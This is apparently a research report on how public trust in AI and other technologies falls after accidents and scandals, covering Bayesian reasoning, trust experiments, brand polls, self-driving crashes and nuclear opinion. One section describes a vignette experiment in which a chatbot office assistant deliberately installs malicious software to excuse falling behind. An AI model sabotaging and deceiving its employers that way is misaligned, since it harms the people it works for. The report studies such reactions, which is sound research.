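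$$n=\frac{\ln 5}{\ln (0.99/0.95)}\approx 39$$

A person who reasons perfectly, with no bias towards bad news, would therefore need about 39 years without an accident to regain the trust lost after one. The figure assumes that operators never change. If managers reform after an accident, or new owners replace them, their past record is a weaker guide to the future and trust can reasonably return sooner.

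The asymmetry is this large because accidents are rare. If *a* is the yearly accident rate of careful operators and *b* that of careless ones, the general formula is

$$n=\frac{\ln (b/a)}{\ln \big((1-a)/(1-b)\big)}$$

If the failure rates are ten times higher, at 10% for careful developers and 50% for careless ones, a failure still multiplies the odds of "careless" by 5, but a success now multiplies the odds of "careful" by 1.8, so three successes more than offset one failure. A chatbot's everyday answers are closer to this second case. Someone who gets a wrong answer about a train time has many chances in the same week to see the chatbot do better. But someone who reads that a developer nearly lost control of a model gets no such regular evidence, because most days without a disaster would look the same whether or not the developer was careful. Confidence in a product could therefore recover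 within days, while trust in the company's management of severe risks takes years.

This asymmetry does not have to reduce trust over time. If a person thinks there is a 10% chance that an operator is careless, an accident raises that to about 36%, and a year without one lowers it to about 9.6%. But given this person's beliefs, an accident has only a 1.4% chance of happening in any year, so the rare large rise in suspicion and the frequent small fall cancel exactly on average.

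Slovic's ratio of 1.5 to 1 can't be compared with this much larger number, because his students used a rating scale, which does not measure odds, and most of his good news was more informative than an uneventful year. Still, the calculation shows that a larger reaction to bad news is not in itself evidence of bias.

### What would show a bias?

To show that people overreact to an accident, researchers could find a good event that is as strong a sign of care as the accident is of carelessness. For example, a surprise inspection might be so strict that careful operators pass it in 5% of years and careless ones in 1%. Passing would multiply the odds that an operator is careful by 5, so an accident and a pass together should leave people's opinion of the operator where it began. If people who hear about both still think worse of the operator than before, they are giving the accident more weight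 than the evidence supports.

People may disagree about how often careful and careless operators have accidents or pass inspections. A better experiment would first ask respondents for their estimates, then use those estimates to calculate how far each person's opinion should shift. It should also ask separately how likely the operator is to be careless and whether the respondent would rely on it. A parent who thinks there is a 36% chance that a school bus company is careless may sensibly stop using it because so much is at stake, without having misjudged the odds.

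The result from Cvetkovich and colleagues is some evidence of a bias. In the example above, a trusting person whose suspicion starts at 10% becomes 26 percentage points more suspicious after an accident. A distrustful person who starts at 90% rises only eight points, to about 98%, because there was little trust left to lose. Measured in odds, the accident is equally informative to both. By either measure, distrustful people should not find bad news more informative than trusting people do, but in the nuclear survey they did. An accident would be more informative to someone who believes that careful operators almost never have accidents, but there is no obvious reason why people who distrust the industry should believe this more than others do.

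The undecided respondents in Britain are weaker evidence. They had no firm opinion to protect, so confirmation of prior belief doesn't easily explain why bad news affected them more. But bad news about food safety may have been more diagnostic than good news, as it is in the plant example. Poortinga and Pidgeon say only that it may have been more informative to these people, which leaves both possibilities open.

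### Learning from an AI's mistakes

Li and Steyvers (2026) ran the clearest test of diagnosticity with AI in *Learning to Trust*. They recruited 200 people online and showed them 50 short animations of coloured dots. After each one, an AI said which colour had the most dots and gave its confidence as a percentage. Participants judged whether the AI was right, learned at once whether they had judged correctly, and earned a cent each time they had. The dot counts were equal, so people could do well only by working out how the AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy.

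The AI was right half the time for all participants, but it was overconfident with some and underconfident with others. Participants adjusted to both. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers as correct in the early rounds, but only 19% in the late ones.

Li and Steyvers described this learning with a model in which each participant has a baseline level of trust, *b*, that changes after every round:

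$$b_{t+1}=b_t+\alpha_{g}\,(g_t-v_t)$$

Here *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, *v* is how likely the participant thought a right answer was, and *α* is the learning rate, which can differ between right and wrong answers. Participants learned more from whichever outcome was more informative, which was errors for the overconfident AI and successes for the underconfident one. A plain negativity bias would have made them learn faster from wrong answers whatever the AI was like.

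In the model, high expectations can also produce an asymmetry without any difference in learning rates. At the start, participants thought the AI was about 65% likely to be right when it reported 50% confidence. A wrong answer then falls below that expectation by 0.65 and a right one exceeds it by 0.35, so the wrong answer lowers baseline trust almost twice as much as the right one raises it. By the same logic, someone who expects an AI to fail should learn more from its successes.

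Some participants could not give up their initial beliefs. In another version of the experiment, the AI was more likely to be wrong when it stated higher confidence, and 44% of participants never learned to do well, compared with under 15% in the other versions. People can evidently adjust to an AI that exaggerates more easily than to one that contradicts their basic idea of what confidence means.

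These results may not carry over to public trust. Nobody was at risk, at most 50 cents depended on the judgements, and feedback came within seconds. People formed confidence in a tool based on its record, not trust in the people responsible for it. Few members of the public will see 50 scored examples of how an AI company handles danger.

Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) review the wider research in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* and report that trust in an AI system declines quickly when people see it make mistakes, especially on tasks they consider easy. The finding about easy tasks fits diagnosticity well, because failing at a task that even a mediocre system should manage suggests that something is badly wrong, whereas a good system might well fail at a hard task.

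Everett and colleagues also distinguish trust in a system's performance from trust in its morality, which includes whether people see it as ethical and sincere. Good and bad news may affect the two differently. A weak chess program can't beat a grandmaster by luck, but a strong one can blunder, so a win may reveal more about ability than a mistake does. Honesty works the other way round, since even a dishonest company tells the truth most of the time, so a lie reveals more than a true statement does. If people reason this way about AI, proving a famous theorem could greatly increase confidence in a model's abilities, while one exposed lie could reduce trust in its developer by more than years of candour had increased it.

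Personal experience of AI does not always change people's wider views. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an experiment in which either a human manager or an algorithm assigned workers their tasks. Working for the algorithm affected job satisfaction and performance. But when researchers surveyed the workers weeks later, neither good nor bad experiences of it had changed their views on using AI in policing, welfare or education. Reading expert commentary did change those views. In the Reddit posts, by contrast, people most often gave their own experience as the reason for trusting or distrusting generative AI. The findings probably differ because the posters were judging a product they used, while the workers were judging how governments should use AI, and they could learn little about that from a temporary job.

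### Does news of progress build trust in AI?

Good news about AI appears to produce less trust than good news about other science. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, ran a survey experiment with 1,491 American adults from a probability-based panel in March and April 2024. They randomly assigned 744 people to read three short articles about advances in AI and 747 to read three about advances that did not involve AI. Each set had one article on language, one on medicine and one on romantic relationships. After each article, readers rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the advance, based on what they had read.

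Readers trusted the AI advances less than the others in all three areas. The gap was 0.75 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary) for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for relationships. The gap in medicine came almost entirely from women, since men trusted the two advances about equally.

Differences between the articles may account for part of the gap. In the language pair, one group read about the models behind ChatGPT and the other about how babies learn language through rhythm. In the relationships pair, one group read about romantic chatbots and the other about the brain chemistry of love. Trusting a romantic chatbot is very different from trusting a finding about brain chemistry. The medical articles, about an AI that detects cervical cancer and an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer, were the most alike and produced by far the smallest gap.

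Nikolova and Angrisani also asked readers whether they understood the advance, whether it could benefit humanity, and whether it made them afraid or excited. Differences in these answers accounted for about 90% of the gap in medicine, 64% in relationships and 46% in language. The main factor was fear in language, a lack of excitement in medicine, and a lower perceived benefit to society in relationships. But readers gave these answers at the same time as their trust ratings, and someone who distrusts a romantic chatbot for other reasons may see little benefit in it because of that distrust.

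The experiment cannot show whether news of progress builds trust. It had no group that read nothing, and nobody rated the advances before reading, so trust in AI could have risen, fallen or stayed the same in both groups. It also doesn't test the asymmetry principle, since every article reported an advance. Still, it suggests that companies may struggle to offset an accident by announcing an AI breakthrough. Readers may give the breakthrough less credit because it involves AI, even when they hold the accident fully against the company.

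No one appears to have published a direct repeat of Slovic's survey for AI, in which people would rate how good and bad news about a developer's management of its systems affects their trust. Such a survey would be cheap, but a simple copy would do little to distinguish between the possible explanations. Negativity bias and diagnosticity both predict that bad news would have the larger average effect. Confirmation of prior belief predicts the same, because more Americans are negative than positive about AI.

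A more useful version would measure people's opinion of AI first and compare supporters, opponents and the undecided. It would pair each piece of bad news with good news of the same form, such as a falsified safety test with an honest report of a failed one, or a weak rule for halting a dangerous model with a strict one. It would also ask participants how likely a careful developer and a careless one would be to produce each item. If undecided people still reacted more strongly to bad news after the researchers adjusted for those answers, negativity bias would be the best explanation. News of a dangerous flaw caught in time would need its own category, because Eiser and White found that even a false alarm can raise trust when managers are open about it.

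## Does one AI system's failure lower trust in the others?

In experiments, people who read about one AI system's misconduct or mistakes tend to think worse of other AI systems too, an effect researchers call spillover. Polls about real companies show less spillover. Over the year to April 2026, Americans came to trust some AI companies more and others less.

Spillover matters because careful companies lose trust when careless ones fail. Suppose ten equally trusted companies sell chatbots, and a scandal at one lowers trust in it by 10 points and in each of the others by 4. The other nine lose 36 points in total. Each also ends up only 6 points ahead of the offender, instead of 10 without spillover, so being careful gives it less of an advantage.

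### The saboteur in the office

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested spillover in two online experiments. In the first, 720 Americans read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a person. In half the stories, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted the whole department. In the other half, it downloaded ordinary software by the standard procedure. Readers then rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant was to do bad things, such as breaking the law when an authority figure had told it not to. They also rated chatbot or human assistants in general.

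The second experiment, with 684 people, used the same story, but the assistant was named Ezal and the questions were about all AIs and all humans.

| Group that readers rated | Rating after ordinary download | Rating after sabotage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

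In the first experiment, the sabotage hurt the reputation of both AI and human assistants, and the difference between them could be due to chance. In the second, it hurt only the reputation of AIs. The rating of the AI Ezal rose by 2.79 points, and the rating of AIs in general changed about 40% as much. In statistical terms, the spillover was moderate. The assistant's conduct explained about 13% of the remaining variation in the group ratings in the first experiment and 6% in the second, where the difference between AIs and humans explained another 4%.

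"Double standard" is a slightly misleading name for this result. Even after the sabotage, readers thought AIs in general were less likely to do wrong than humans. They had also met thousands of people and few AIs, so a single case of wrongdoing would change their view of AIs more than their view of humans even if they reasoned perfectly. The first experiment is the fairer comparison because chatbot assistants and human assistants are both narrow groups, and the AI had no clear disadvantage there.

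After the sabotage, readers rated the human Ezal worse (5.58) than the AI Ezal (5.17). *Why human mistakes hurt more?* also found, with 250 participants, that human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors. An AI can apparently anger people less than a human would and still do more damage to the reputation of its group.

Both experiments included only a harmful act and a neutral one, so the results leave open whether a helpful act by one AI would improve the reputation of other AIs.

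### Errors in government benefits

In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung examined mistakes instead of misconduct, in 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one study, people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the cut and half that a person had. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely an algorithm, or a person, working for the state of Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was about the same, roughly a third of a standard deviation, in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

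Every group in these studies read about a failure, so the results don't rule out that participants already thought algorithms were worse than people at this job.

Better evidence comes from a study of 403 people, some of whom also read that states use different contractors to build their algorithms, which have little in common. This lowered the rating of the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, about half a standard deviation, and left it close to the rating for a person. A general dislike of algorithms can't easily explain the drop, because both groups rated an algorithm. But the note emphasized the differences so strongly that it made the expected answer nearly obvious.

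Human oversight appeared to help even more. In the second state, the rating was 4.30 when a person would make the final decision and 5.39 when an algorithm worked alone. Longoni and colleagues conclude that oversight stops blame from spreading. But participants may have expected the person to catch mistakes, which would lower the rating even if they had never heard of the first failure.

People were also less willing to apply for benefits or consumer protection after an algorithm's failure than after a person's. Their expectation of further errors accounted for only 24% to 30% of that gap in the three studies that measured it. Much of the rest could be a preference for dealing with a human.

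### Why blame might spread

Longoni and colleagues argue that people see AI systems as one group whose members are all alike. In one study, 502 participants rated the similarity of algorithms at 5.60 out of 7 and the similarity of people doing the same work at 4.46. This difference accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected failure between algorithms and people. Participants who scored well on a test of knowledge about AI generalised just as much as other participants.

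Government algorithms probably aren't very similar to each other, since agencies hire different contractors or build their own. But chatbot developers use much the same methods, and many chatbot products run on the same few models, so a flaw in one is some evidence of a flaw in another.

Another reason, suggested by research on automation, is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. Longoni and colleagues describe work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people had no preference between a human adviser and an algorithm when they knew nothing about how either had performed. After seeing mistakes, they cut their reliance on the algorithm more than on the human. A paper summarised by The Living Library calls this "asymmetrical forgiveness". Expecting perfection could also help blame spread, because if someone believes that computers never get sums wrong, one computer's mistake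 disproves that belief about all of them.

Longoni and colleagues reject this explanation because, they argue, people with higher standards for machines would have applied them even to algorithms that had little in common. But their test was weak, because every participant had just read that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are inaccurate, so few can have expected perfection from anyone. Few Americans seem to expect it from chatbots either, since few in the Quinnipiac poll thought they could usually trust AI's information. High expectations are therefore more likely to spread blame among benefit calculators or self-driving cars than among chatbots.

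Expectations may also depend on the task. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes an abstract reporting that people infer too much from an AI's failure at something humans find easy. But *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, an experiment with 577 people, found that errors on easy diagrams did not discourage use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

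People may also think that an AI can't learn from its mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that this belief leads people to avoid algorithms' advice, and that stressing an algorithm's ability to learn makes them less reluctant to take it. Someone who holds this belief may also expect other AI systems to keep making the first one's mistake. If so, a developer that shows how it has corrected a fault may protect trust in its rivals' systems as well as its own.

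### What people do when they have something to lose

In all the spillover studies so far, participants were given short stories about systems they had never used and answered questions within minutes. These studies can't show whether the effect lasts, but real self-driving accidents can help answer that question.

Experiments in which people watch an AI at work find some carry-over. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated AI for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures. For each extra 10 points people gave the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. This study tested only one system, but Biswas and colleagues also report that Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, found people less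 willing to use unrelated algorithms after one had performed badly.

The main evidence against spillover comes from 21 studies of nearly 12,000 people by Annabelle Roberts, Emma Levine and Jane Risen, described in McCombs School of Business' *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust*. In ten of the studies, participants played online games in which they decided whether to trust a partner with money. Players trusted the next stranger less after a partner cheated and more after a partner was honest, though the effect of honesty was only about half as large. Distrust did not spread from one algorithm to the next, even when the first one kept all the money. *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025), which used repeated trust games, also found that trust in AI appeared more resilient than trust in people.

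Roberts concludes that people don't judge AI agents as a group, which is the opposite of what Longoni and colleagues found. The difference between betrayal and error can't fully explain the conflict, because Ezal's sabotage was deliberate and still lowered people's opinion of other AIs. The method may matter more. Asking people how likely other AIs are to misbehave encourages them to generalise, whereas a game only records what they do. Players may also have assumed that someone had programmed the greedy algorithm for that one game, in which case they could infer nothing from it about the next. The games come closer to measuring trust as a willingness to rely on AI, but playing them is very different from deciding whether to use a rival's chatbot after a scandal.

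### Trust in particular companies

What or whom a news story blames may affect how far distrust spreads. In another study by Longoni and colleagues, 299 people read that an algorithm, a person or a brand had miscalculated unemployment benefits. They rated the chance that another of the same kind would fail at 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands. Most assumed that humans were behind the brand's error. A headline that blames a company's managers may therefore damage trust in its rivals less than one that blames AI.

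*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) has the most useful data on real companies, drawn from Morning Consult's daily surveys of American adults. It reports net trust, which is the share who trust a brand to do the right thing minus the share who don't.

| Brand | Change in net trust, April 2025 to April 2026 (points) | No opinion, March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | +6.0 | 47% |
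| Anthropic | +1.4 | 73% |
| Apple Intelligence | +1.2 | not given |
| Microsoft Copilot | −0.6 | 47% |
| DeepSeek | −1.5 | 68% |
| OpenAI | −2.2 | 44% |
| Character.AI | −2.5 | 64% |
| Meta AI | −5.0 | 32% |
| Perplexity | −5.4 | 68% |
| xAI | −5.5 | 80% |

The average change was a fall of 1.4 points, but the best and worst changes were 11.5 points apart. If one company's troubles had seriously hurt them all, the brands should have moved more closely together. Morning Consult surveys between 700 and 5,000 people a month about each brand. Even with 5,000 respondents, the changes for Anthropic and OpenAI could be due to chance, but the rise for Gemini and the fall for xAI are probably real unless the samples were close to 700.

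The yearly figures obscure a rise and fall that looks more like spillover. Average net trust in the ten brands rose from about 6 in January 2025 to 12 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Laughlin notes that the drop coincided with news of deepfakes, layoffs that companies attributed to AI, and mental-health and privacy incidents involving leading chatbots. However, party cues seem a more likely explanation than incidents, because the drop was concentrated among Democrats, whose net trust fell from above 12 to 7.4 while Republicans' stayed near 18.

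Americans may also distrust "AI" without distrusting the products they know. According to Laughlin, the share who said they did not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026, but trust in Gemini kept rising. In Australia, net trust in ChatGPT fell by 6.5 points in the year to April 2026, while net trust in Gemini rose by 3.2.

People who know AI companies distinguish between them. For its 2026 reputation ranking, The Harris Poll (2026) asked respondents to rate only companies they knew at least somewhat, and each company received about 325 ratings. The Washington Times reported that OpenAI came 68th, far behind Anthropic. According to Axios, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from a one-point gap in 2024. Anthropic's gap was one point, even though the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after the company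 refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

Changes in brand preference are poor evidence of whether distrust of one AI system spreads to others. YouGov (2026) found that between February and July 2026 the share of consumers who preferred ChatGPT fell by 5.9 points and the share who preferred Gemini rose by 6.8. Each person could name only one favourite, so a loss for one brand tends to appear as a gain for others, even if people have come to think less of them all.

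Most Americans know much less about these companies than the people surveyed for the Harris ranking. Slingshot Strategies (2026) asked about six AI companies and found that most respondents did not know enough to tell them apart. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% had heard of ChatGPT but only 51% had heard of Claude. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44% used ChatGPT and 6% used Claude. A company's failures probably affect trust in its competitors more when the company is well known. Longoni and colleagues cite research showing that a scandal is more likely to hurt competitors when the offender is typical of its industry, as when trouble over Burger King's meat lowers opinion of Wendy's. For many people ChatGPT is the typical AI product, so a scandal involving it would probably hurt Anthropic more than a scandal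 involving Claude would hurt OpenAI.

Participants in the experiments knew only that the second system was an AI, and most Americans know little more than that about Anthropic or xAI. Spillover should therefore be strongest for little-known companies and weaker for a chatbot that someone uses every day. Net trust is a poor measure of spillover to little-known companies because people with no opinion count as zero. Another company's scandal may already have made someone less inclined to trust a small, careful developer they have never heard of, but the poll will not show this until they form an opinion of that developer.

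## How far does trust fall after a real accident, and how long does it take to recover?

After a fatal accident, trust in a technology can drop within days and recover most of the loss within months. Some attitudes take decades to recover, but so much else changes in that time that it is hard to tell how much of the damage the accident caused. The best-timed evidence comes from self-driving cars, which are AI systems that people encounter on the street, and the longest record comes from nuclear power.

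### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. An online survey about self-driving cars happened to be running at the time, from about two weeks before the crash until 30 April. *Automated Vehicle Failure* (Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues, 2022) compares the Americans who answered the survey before the crash with those who answered after it, 1,409 in all. This is a natural experiment, in which a real event, rather than a researcher, divides people into comparable groups.

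Ratings of the cars for general impression, trust, acceptance and perceived safety all fell significantly after the crash. The first three were back at their old levels about a month later, but perceived safety was still lower when the survey closed, six weeks after the crash. People apparently came to trust the cars again while still considering them more dangerous than before.

The survey took only eight weeks, so slow changes such as a new president or rising fear for jobs can't explain the fall. But the people who answered in April may have differed from those who answered in early March. A second fatal crash also happened five days after the first, when a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a highway median in California. Only answers from the five days between the crashes could show the effect of the Uber crash alone.

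The recovery may also have been less complete than it looks. If responses came in evenly, about 175 people answered each week. On a yes-or-no question, chance could then produce a difference of about nine points between one week and the two weeks before the crash. Trust could therefore have remained five points below its earlier level and still appeared to have recovered.

### Larger and smaller swings

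Other measures from the same period moved by very different amounts. The American Automobile Association (AAA) found that the share of US drivers who would be too afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 63% in December 2017 to 73% in April 2018. Among millennials, it rose from 49% to 64% (Korosec 2018: *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*).

A ten-point rise is too large to be sampling error in polls of about a thousand people. However, Fortune (2017) reported that 78% were afraid in early 2017, the same as the year before, so fear was still lower after the crash than a year earlier. No obvious event explains the 15-point drop during 2017. If the December figure was unusually low, fear would probably have risen somewhat by April even without a crash.

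The polling company Morning Consult asked adults whether self-driving cars were safer than human drivers. In January 2018, 33% said safer and 36% said less safe. At the end of March, 27% said safer and 50% said less safe, a change that *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018) reports as a net swing of 20 points. The "less safe" share rose by more than the "safer" share fell because the share who gave neither answer shrank from 31% to 23%. Some of the new critics had probably never trusted the cars and were forming an opinion for the first time.

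The largest change was on Twitter. In *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology*, Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues (2021) collected more than 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the two crashes. Among tweets about self-driving technology, the negative share rose from 14% to 46%. Among tweets about Uber, it rose only from 19% to 30%.

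Tweets are better evidence of what people are talking about than of how many have changed their minds, so this 32-point jump does not mean that a third of the public turned against self-driving cars. People choose when to tweet, and those with something bad to say are more likely to do so after a fatal crash. Software that scores the sentiment of tweets may also count a neutral news report as negative because it contains words such as "killed" and "crash".

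The smallest change followed an earlier crash, in May 2016, which killed the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot. Fortune reported that consumers' interest in self-driving cars fell by about three points after news of the crash came out on 30 June, while awareness of the technology rose by about ten. The consultancy AlixPartners surveyed more than 1,500 Americans in mid-July, and with samples of that size, a three-point difference between two polls could be due to chance. The Boston Consulting Group found no significant change in opinion over the year.

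AlixPartners and Morning Consult both polled people about two weeks after the news, so timing can't explain why one found a much smaller change than the other. But one asked about interest and the other about safety, and a person can be interested in a technology while thinking it less safe than a human driver. The victims also differed, because the Tesla driver had chosen to use Autopilot, whereas Herzberg was crossing a road and had not chosen to be involved with the technology. Far more people cross roads than will ever buy a Tesla. In AAA's April 2018 poll, 63% said they would feel less safe walking or cycling near a self-driving car.

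Timing probably explains part of the difference between the Morning Consult and AAA results for 2018. Morning Consult finished its interviews two weeks after the crash, and AAA conducted its interviews later. If most of the lost trust returned within a month, as Tapiro and colleagues found, a poll in late April would have missed much of the drop.

Some people who knew the cars well blamed Uber. In Bike Pittsburgh's *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019), 60% of respondents said that Herzberg's death had not changed their opinion about sharing the road with self-driving cars, while 37% said it had made them more negative. In their comments, many distinguished the technology from the company, which they accused of making excuses and blaming the victim. Respondents also felt slightly safer around self-driving cars than those in the group's 2017 survey, before her death.

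Nearly half of the 795 respondents were members of the cycling group that ran the survey, so they were far from typical. People are also poor judges of how much an event has changed their opinions. Still, many respondents had cycled or walked beside the cars Uber had tested in Pittsburgh since 2016. If their answers are any guide, a company that handles an accident badly can lose trust while its rivals do not.

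### Did years of driving restore trust?

Fear of self-driving cars was lower in 2025 than just after the Tempe crash, but it did not fall steadily. The table combines AAA's polls with the market researcher JD Power's 0-to-100 index of comfort with self-driving cars and willingness to buy them.

| Date | AAA: afraid to ride | AAA: would trust | JD Power index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 78% | – | – |
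| Early 2017 | 78% | – | – |
| December 2017 | 63% | – | – |
| April 2018 | 73% | 20% | – |
| 2019 | 71% | – | – |
| 2021 | – | – | 42 |
| 2022 | 55% | 15% | 39 |
| 2023 | 68% | – | 37 |
| 2024 | 66% | 9% | 39 |
| 2025 | 61% | 13% | – |
| 2026 | – | – | 39 |

The 2019 figure comes from *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*, and the 2022 to 2024 figures come from Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*. The 61% for 2025 comes from KQAK's *AAA*, and the recent shares of people who would trust a self-driving car come from Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*.

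A year after the Tempe crash, AAA's measure of fear had barely fallen. It was down to 55% by 2022, but then rose 13 points in a single year. That rise was larger than the one after Tempe, and it did not follow any accident as famous. Smaller changes may be due to chance. AAA's 2025 poll had 888 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 points, and two polls of that size could differ by as much as six points by chance.

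The 2023 rise also came before the accident that ended the Cruise robotaxi service. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and said the company had not at first shown it footage of the dragging.

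National surveys show no lasting effect. JD Power collected its 2023 data before the accident and published them two days after it, in *Stakes are High and Consumer Confidence is Fragile for Automated Vehicles* (2023). Its index rose by two points the next year, and AAA's measure of fear fell by two points between 2023 and early 2024. But if the accident frightened people for only a month, as the Tempe crash seems to have done, neither series would show it.

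On 11 November 2026, California barred the robotaxi company Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which said there were no collisions or injuries, then paused freeway rides nationwide, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The 2026 national polls on driverless cars were taken months earlier, so they can't show any effect.

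Those polls came after a long run of safe driving. Fortune also reported Waymo's own finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), which surveyed 2,898 vehicle owners in April, found the index unchanged from 2024. More people understood what a fully self-driving car is, 58% compared with 43%, but they were no more comfortable with one.

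The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports on a yearly probability survey in which comfort with robotaxis and private self-driving cars fell between 2019 and 2025, while comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose. This seems to conflict with AAA's polls, in which fear fell from 71% to 61% over the same years, possibly because the foundation included only drivers who were at least somewhat familiar with vehicle automation. In 2019 many of those drivers were probably enthusiasts. As the cars became better known, drivers who were more sceptical would have joined the group and lowered its average comfort, even if no individual had changed their mind.

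None of these series shows a clear gain in trust from the safe miles. That is not very surprising, because a year without an accident is weak evidence of care when accidents are rare, and few Americans follow crash statistics. Pew Research Center's *Americans had concerns about self-driving cars before fatal Arizona accident* reports that 56% did not want to ride in a self-driving car in May 2017, ten months before Herzberg's death, so even a full recovery to that level would have left most people unwilling.

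### People who have ridden in one

In a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 American adults, 40% of people who had already ridden in a driverless car were very or extremely comfortable with the idea, but only 5% of everyone else felt the same (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Overall, 71% would be uncomfortable.

Part of this gap must come from who chooses to ride, since a nervous person is unlikely to order a robotaxi. JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024), a survey from August 2024, can roughly separate the two explanations. In it, 76% of riders were confident in fully self-driving cars, compared with 34% of people who had seen robotaxis in their own city but never ridden in one, and 20% of the general population.

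These observers had not chosen to ride, so their extra 14 points are better evidence that exposure itself builds confidence. But people in San Francisco or Los Angeles may have been keener on new technology before the robotaxis arrived. The remaining 42-point gap between observers and riders could come from the ride, from self-selection or from both.

Riders were also more positive before the Cruise accident. Assembly's *Consumers Are Souring on Autonomous Vehicles* reports that in 2023 riders scored 67 on JD Power's index, compared with 37 for everyone else. Ten months after the accident, riders were still highly confident, but JD Power's two studies used different measures, so we can't tell whether riders' confidence had fallen. The pattern is similar for partial automation. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that drivers who used features such as automatic emergency braking were 68% more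 likely to trust semi-autonomous cars.

Even if riding caused the whole 35-point difference in the Pew survey, it would add less than two points to the national total, because only 5% of adults are riders. This may be the simplest reason why national polls have stayed flat despite millions of safe trips. Chatbots may be different, because far more people use them.

### Nuclear power after three accidents

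Pollsters have asked Americans about nuclear power for half a century, through three major accidents. In most of the long-running series, they ask whether to build more plants. The answers depend on trust, but also on how much electricity people think the country needs, so they measure trust less precisely than the questions about self-driving cars. ABC News/Washington Post's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Spikes* (2011) gives one of the most detailed series, in which the figures up to 1980 come from the pollster Harris, alone or with ABC News.

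| Date | Favour more plants | Oppose | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1976 | 61% | 22% | |
| 5 April 1979 | 52% | 42% | One week after Three Mile Island |
| 15 April 1979 | 44% | 43% | |
| 22 May 1979 | 52% | 42% | |
| November 1980 | 47% | 47% | |
| April 1983 | 27% | 65% | |
| January 1985 | 26% | 67% | |
| 30 April 1986 | 28% | 68% | Four days after Chernobyl |
| 19 May 1986 | 19% | 78% | |
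| March 1990 | 22% | 76% | |
| June 2001 | 42% | 52% | |
| June 2005 | 34% | 64% | |
| July 2008 | 44% | 53% | |
| April 2011 | 33% | 64% | Five weeks after Fukushima |

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979. Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* reviews more than forty polls from the following months. In the Harris polls, supporters of new plants led opponents by 26 points before the accident. The lead shrank to one point in April, then recovered to 19 by August, regaining 72% of the loss. It disappeared in October and November, around the time the presidential commission on the accident published its report, and returned to 12 points in January 1980.

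A single recovery time would hide this relapse. Polls showed that support had regained most of its losses by August, less than five months after the accident, but by January, after nine months, the net recovery was less than half.

People's view of safety hardly changed. Right after the accident, 30% told Harris that nuclear plants were "not so safe", only two points more than in October 1978. In Tempe, by contrast, perceived safety was the slowest to recover. Americans had heard arguments about nuclear safety for years, and opposition to new plants was already growing. Resources also suggests that people on both sides could see the accident as proof they were right, since the emergency systems had worked and no one was hurt, but perhaps only by luck.

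The largest fall in the table came between November 1980 and April 1983, when support dropped from 47% to 27% without any major accident. The series changed pollsters between those dates, so part of the 20-point drop may come from a difference in polling methods. But Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* also finds that support for new plants took three years to drop after Three Mile Island. It attributes the drop to the end of the energy crisis, since by 1982 Americans no longer saw a need for the plants.

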